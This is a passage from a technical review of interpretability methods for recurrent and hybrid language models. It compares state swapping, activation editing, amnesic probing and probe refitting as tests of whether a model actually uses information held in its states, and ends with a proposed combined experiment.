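Gates control what enters a state, so replacing the state itself tests more directly whether the model uses its contents. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) replaced states in Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model with eight groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers, each group followed by an attention layer. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key.

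Each test used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. The researchers ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of one group from the first prompt (the donor) into the second (the host), and let the host process its own last token. If the copied states determine what the model looks up, it should answer the donor's question.

| Replaced in the host | Answered the donor's question |
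|---|---:|
| States of the fifth group (layers 16–18) | 99% |
| States of the fourth group (layers 12–14) | 0% |
| States of the first group (layers 0–2) | 0% |
| Last token's input to the fifth group, but not its states | 0% |

The two prompts differ only in the requested key, so the difference between their states must come from that key. The fifth group's states therefore encode the requested key, and the model uses it.

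However, they don't necessarily hold the answer. The model retrieves "wood" from the KV cache, and the fifth group helps form the query that the next attention layer uses to search it. When Zeng and colleagues computed that layer's query without the fifth group, the layer gave most attention to the right entry in only about half the prompts, compared with all of them when they left the group out of the keys instead. The experiment also provides little evidence about long retention, because the researchers started the model's reply with "The value of mango is", which put the requested key only a few tokens back.

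Removing layers would have led to different conclusions. Without the first group's outputs, accuracy fell to 1 per cent, although copying its states never redirected an answer. This group prepares the tokens for later layers, and a simple linear map applied to each token separately could replace it on this task. Removing layers alone would have missed the importance of the fifth group, which normally determines the answer. Without its outputs, the next attention layer's attention to the right entry fell from 83 to 6 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because later attention layers made up for the loss.

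Swaps, too, can miss an effect because of redundancy. Zeng and colleagues also swapped the groups' outputs at the last token instead of their states. Swapping the fifth group's output redirected 99 per cent of answers, but swapping the output of any single layer in that group redirected none. In Granite 4.0 7B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, swapping the output of one important group redirected only 3 to 6 per cent of answers. Swapping two groups together redirected 90 to 100 per cent, depending on the prompt format. A swap may therefore fail only because the experimenter changed too few layers.

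### Edits that change the output but not the answer

A state copied from another prompt is one the model produced itself. Editing a state along a direction found by a probe or lens may create a state the model never produces, and the model's response to it may not reflect how the model normally works.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* edited states along its lens directions on questions that require an intermediate step. For example, if the question asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer becomes "Isaac". Mamba-2's state had given the clearest readings of such intermediate concepts, but editing it across the middle half of the layers produced the answer that matched the edit in only 1 of 90 trials. This is partly because Mamba-2 is weak at these questions, answering only 25 of the 90 correctly before any edit.

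A different edit, which always pushes towards the new concept, was much better at getting that concept named. When applied to both the state and the residual stream, it put the new word among Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials on a simple naming task. On the two-step questions, however, the edited models often answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac", so the edit had made the word more likely without making the model reason from it.

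The same thing can happen in a retention test. If an experimenter adds a trace of "baker" to the state and the model then outputs "baker", the edit may only have made that word more likely. A better check is to also ask a question that depends on the profession, such as what John Doe makes at work. If the answer changes to "bread", the model is more likely to have used the trace as information about his profession.

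Editing more of a model's activations can make an intervention less effective. In Mamba-3, pushing the state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, while pushing the state and the residual stream together never did. A single failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the edited state.

### Erasing what a probe can read

An experimenter can also remove information, rather than replace it, and see whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a property and deleted the directions it used. They repeated this on what was left, with a new probe each time, until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the model on the cleaned representations.

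The method was applied to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, whose representations have 768 numbers. The table gives results for its last layer when the words were visible to the model. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe before deletion | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting as many random directions |
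|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase (always guessing the more common label would score 59 per cent), but deleting this information at the layer tested did no harm. The model may have used it in earlier layers. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more harm than deleting random directions.

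The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because the method had to delete 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random also ruins the model. Elazar and colleagues describe the scores after random deletion as substantially higher for all the properties that mattered, which is hard to justify here, where the random score was 12.3 per cent and the targeted score 7.1 per cent. In another control, they gave the deleted labels back to the model as extra inputs and trained its output layer to use them. This fully restored accuracy for part of speech, but for grammatical relations accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so that deletion had also removed other information.

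The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. After deleting part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, Elazar and colleagues could still decode it from later layers, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual, because those layers had rebuilt it from what remained. They nevertheless assert that a model can't use a property that a probe predicts no better than chance. The small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues are a counterexample, since they repeated sequences that a linear probe could not recover.

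### Fitting a new probe after the deletion

Many studies delete only the direction that their probe found, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can leave the same information elsewhere in the representation. Suppose a representation contains a binary value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one reads y from the second number without error. If the model also reads the second number, its accuracy doesn't change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y.

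Jiang tested this on small transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks trained on three tasks. One task, parity, is to decide at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within two percentage points of the original score in 58 of 60 cases. This check needs only one more probe, and without it a small drop in the model's accuracy can't be interpreted.

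Jiang also rejects the opposite inference, that a large drop means the model needs the information. This goes too far if the question is whether the model *uses* a trace. If deleting the first copy of y ruins the answers and deleting random directions of similar strength doesn't, the model was using that copy. The second copy shows only that another readout could still have recovered the information.

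Jiang then deleted up to 256 directions, one after another, from two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity, following the procedure in *Amnesic Probing*. The effect is measured as the fraction of its lead over chance that a model loses. A model that loses 0.89 of its lead, for example, drops from 99 to about 55 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50.

| Model | New probe after deletion | Cost to the model | Cost of random directions |
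|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-160M (transformer) | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.013 |

In earlier tests on these models, deleting single directions had little or no effect. The larger deletion still left some information behind, especially in Mamba, where a new probe's accuracy was well above chance.

These figures are weaker evidence about memory than they appear. Jiang edited the residual stream after each block, not the recurrent state, and made the deletions in the last two of Mamba's 24 layers and the last three of Pythia's 12. The model has to output parity, so deleting it this close to the output amounts to deleting the answer. In a pure Mamba model, the count must have come through the recurrent states, but the experiment doesn't show which states carried it or in what form.

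A linear probe can miss information that a model still uses. One small Mamba model still solved its task after 23 directions were deleted from its last layer, although a new linear probe then scored 51.4 per cent. Only the output layer, and possibly a normalisation step, came after the deletion. Normalisation is nonlinear because it divides each vector by its own length, so it might have exposed information that the linear probe couldn't read.

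### Edits that work through idle pathways

An edit that produces the expected answer can still mislead researchers about how the model normally computes it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that swapping values along a single direction can produce the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A channel's state is again (a, b), where b is 1 if John Doe is a baker and 0 if he isn't. The layer reads only a, which is 0 in both prompts, and the model says "baker" whenever the read-out is above 0.3. In normal use, this channel has no effect on the answer. Now an experimenter copies the baker prompt's value along the diagonal, which mixes a and b equally, into the other prompt. The baker prompt's state is (0, 1) and the other's is (0, 0), so their difference along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). The edit therefore changes the second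 state to (0.5, 0.5), the read-out rises from 0 to 0.5, and the model says "baker".

The swap took the difference between the prompts from b, which the layer ignores, and used it to change a, which doesn't depend on the profession. It therefore didn't find where the model keeps the profession, though it seems to have. Swapping the whole state gives (0, 1), and the read-out stays at 0. A result is therefore suspect when a swap along one direction works but a swap of the whole component doesn't. This comparison isn't conclusive, since backup components can also hide the effect of a full swap, as Makelov and colleagues note.

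Their examples come from the feed-forward layers of transformers, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. They consider residual-stream edits less prone to the problem. Recurrent states are like the feed-forward layers in this respect, because any single query reads only a small part of a head's state.

### A combined test

Decoding, swapping and erasing have different weaknesses, so an experimenter can use each to check the others. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a purely recurrent model still holds John Doe's profession 1,000 tokens after reading it, and whether the model uses that information. The experimenter writes many phone books, each in 20 versions that differ only in Doe's profession, and ends each version by asking what it is.

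1. *Decode.* Train a probe on each layer's state at the chosen distance, with the controls described for the retention curve.
2. *Swap.* Run the baker and lawyer versions to the same token, then replace the lawyer version's states in some layers with those from the baker version. Check whether the answer changes to "baker".
3. *Narrow the swap.* Exchange only the part of those states along the probe's directions, and compare the result with that of the full swap.
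4. *Erase.* In the same layers, replace the state with the average over all 20 versions of that phone book.
5. *Refit.* Train new probes on the other layers and on later tokens to see whether the profession is still there or comes back.

The swap should cover only some of the layers. If the experimenter replaces every state and convolution buffer, a purely recurrent model must continue exactly as in the baker version, because the rest of the text is the same. That checks the code but doesn't show which layers store the fact. After the swap, the model should still give the same answers about other people in the phone book, and a random change of the same size should not produce "baker".

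Unlike deleting a probe's directions, averaging the states for all 20 professions guarantees that no decoder can recover the profession, because the averaged state is the same for each one. Averaging also avoids the need to find the right directions among a million numbers with a few thousand prompts. But an average of 20 states may be unlike any state the model produces. Accuracy on questions about other people again shows how much general damage the edit has done.

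| Probe | Answer after the swap | Accuracy after erasing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Follows the new value | Falls | The model uses this trace and has no adequate substitute |
| Succeeds | Follows the new value | Stays | The model uses this trace, but can fall back on another copy |
| Succeeds | Stays | Stays | The model does not rely on this trace for this question |
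| Fails | Follows the new value | Falls | The state holds the profession in a form the probe missed |
| Fails | Stays | Stays | These layers have lost it, or other layers outweigh them |

The swap and removal results for Qwen3.5-9B's fifth group fit the second row, but no one decoded the key from its states in that experiment. Larson's DeltaNet model is closest to the fourth row, because it failed once he zeroed a state that his probes couldn't read. For results in the third and last rows, the experimenter should repeat the swap with more layers and other questions.
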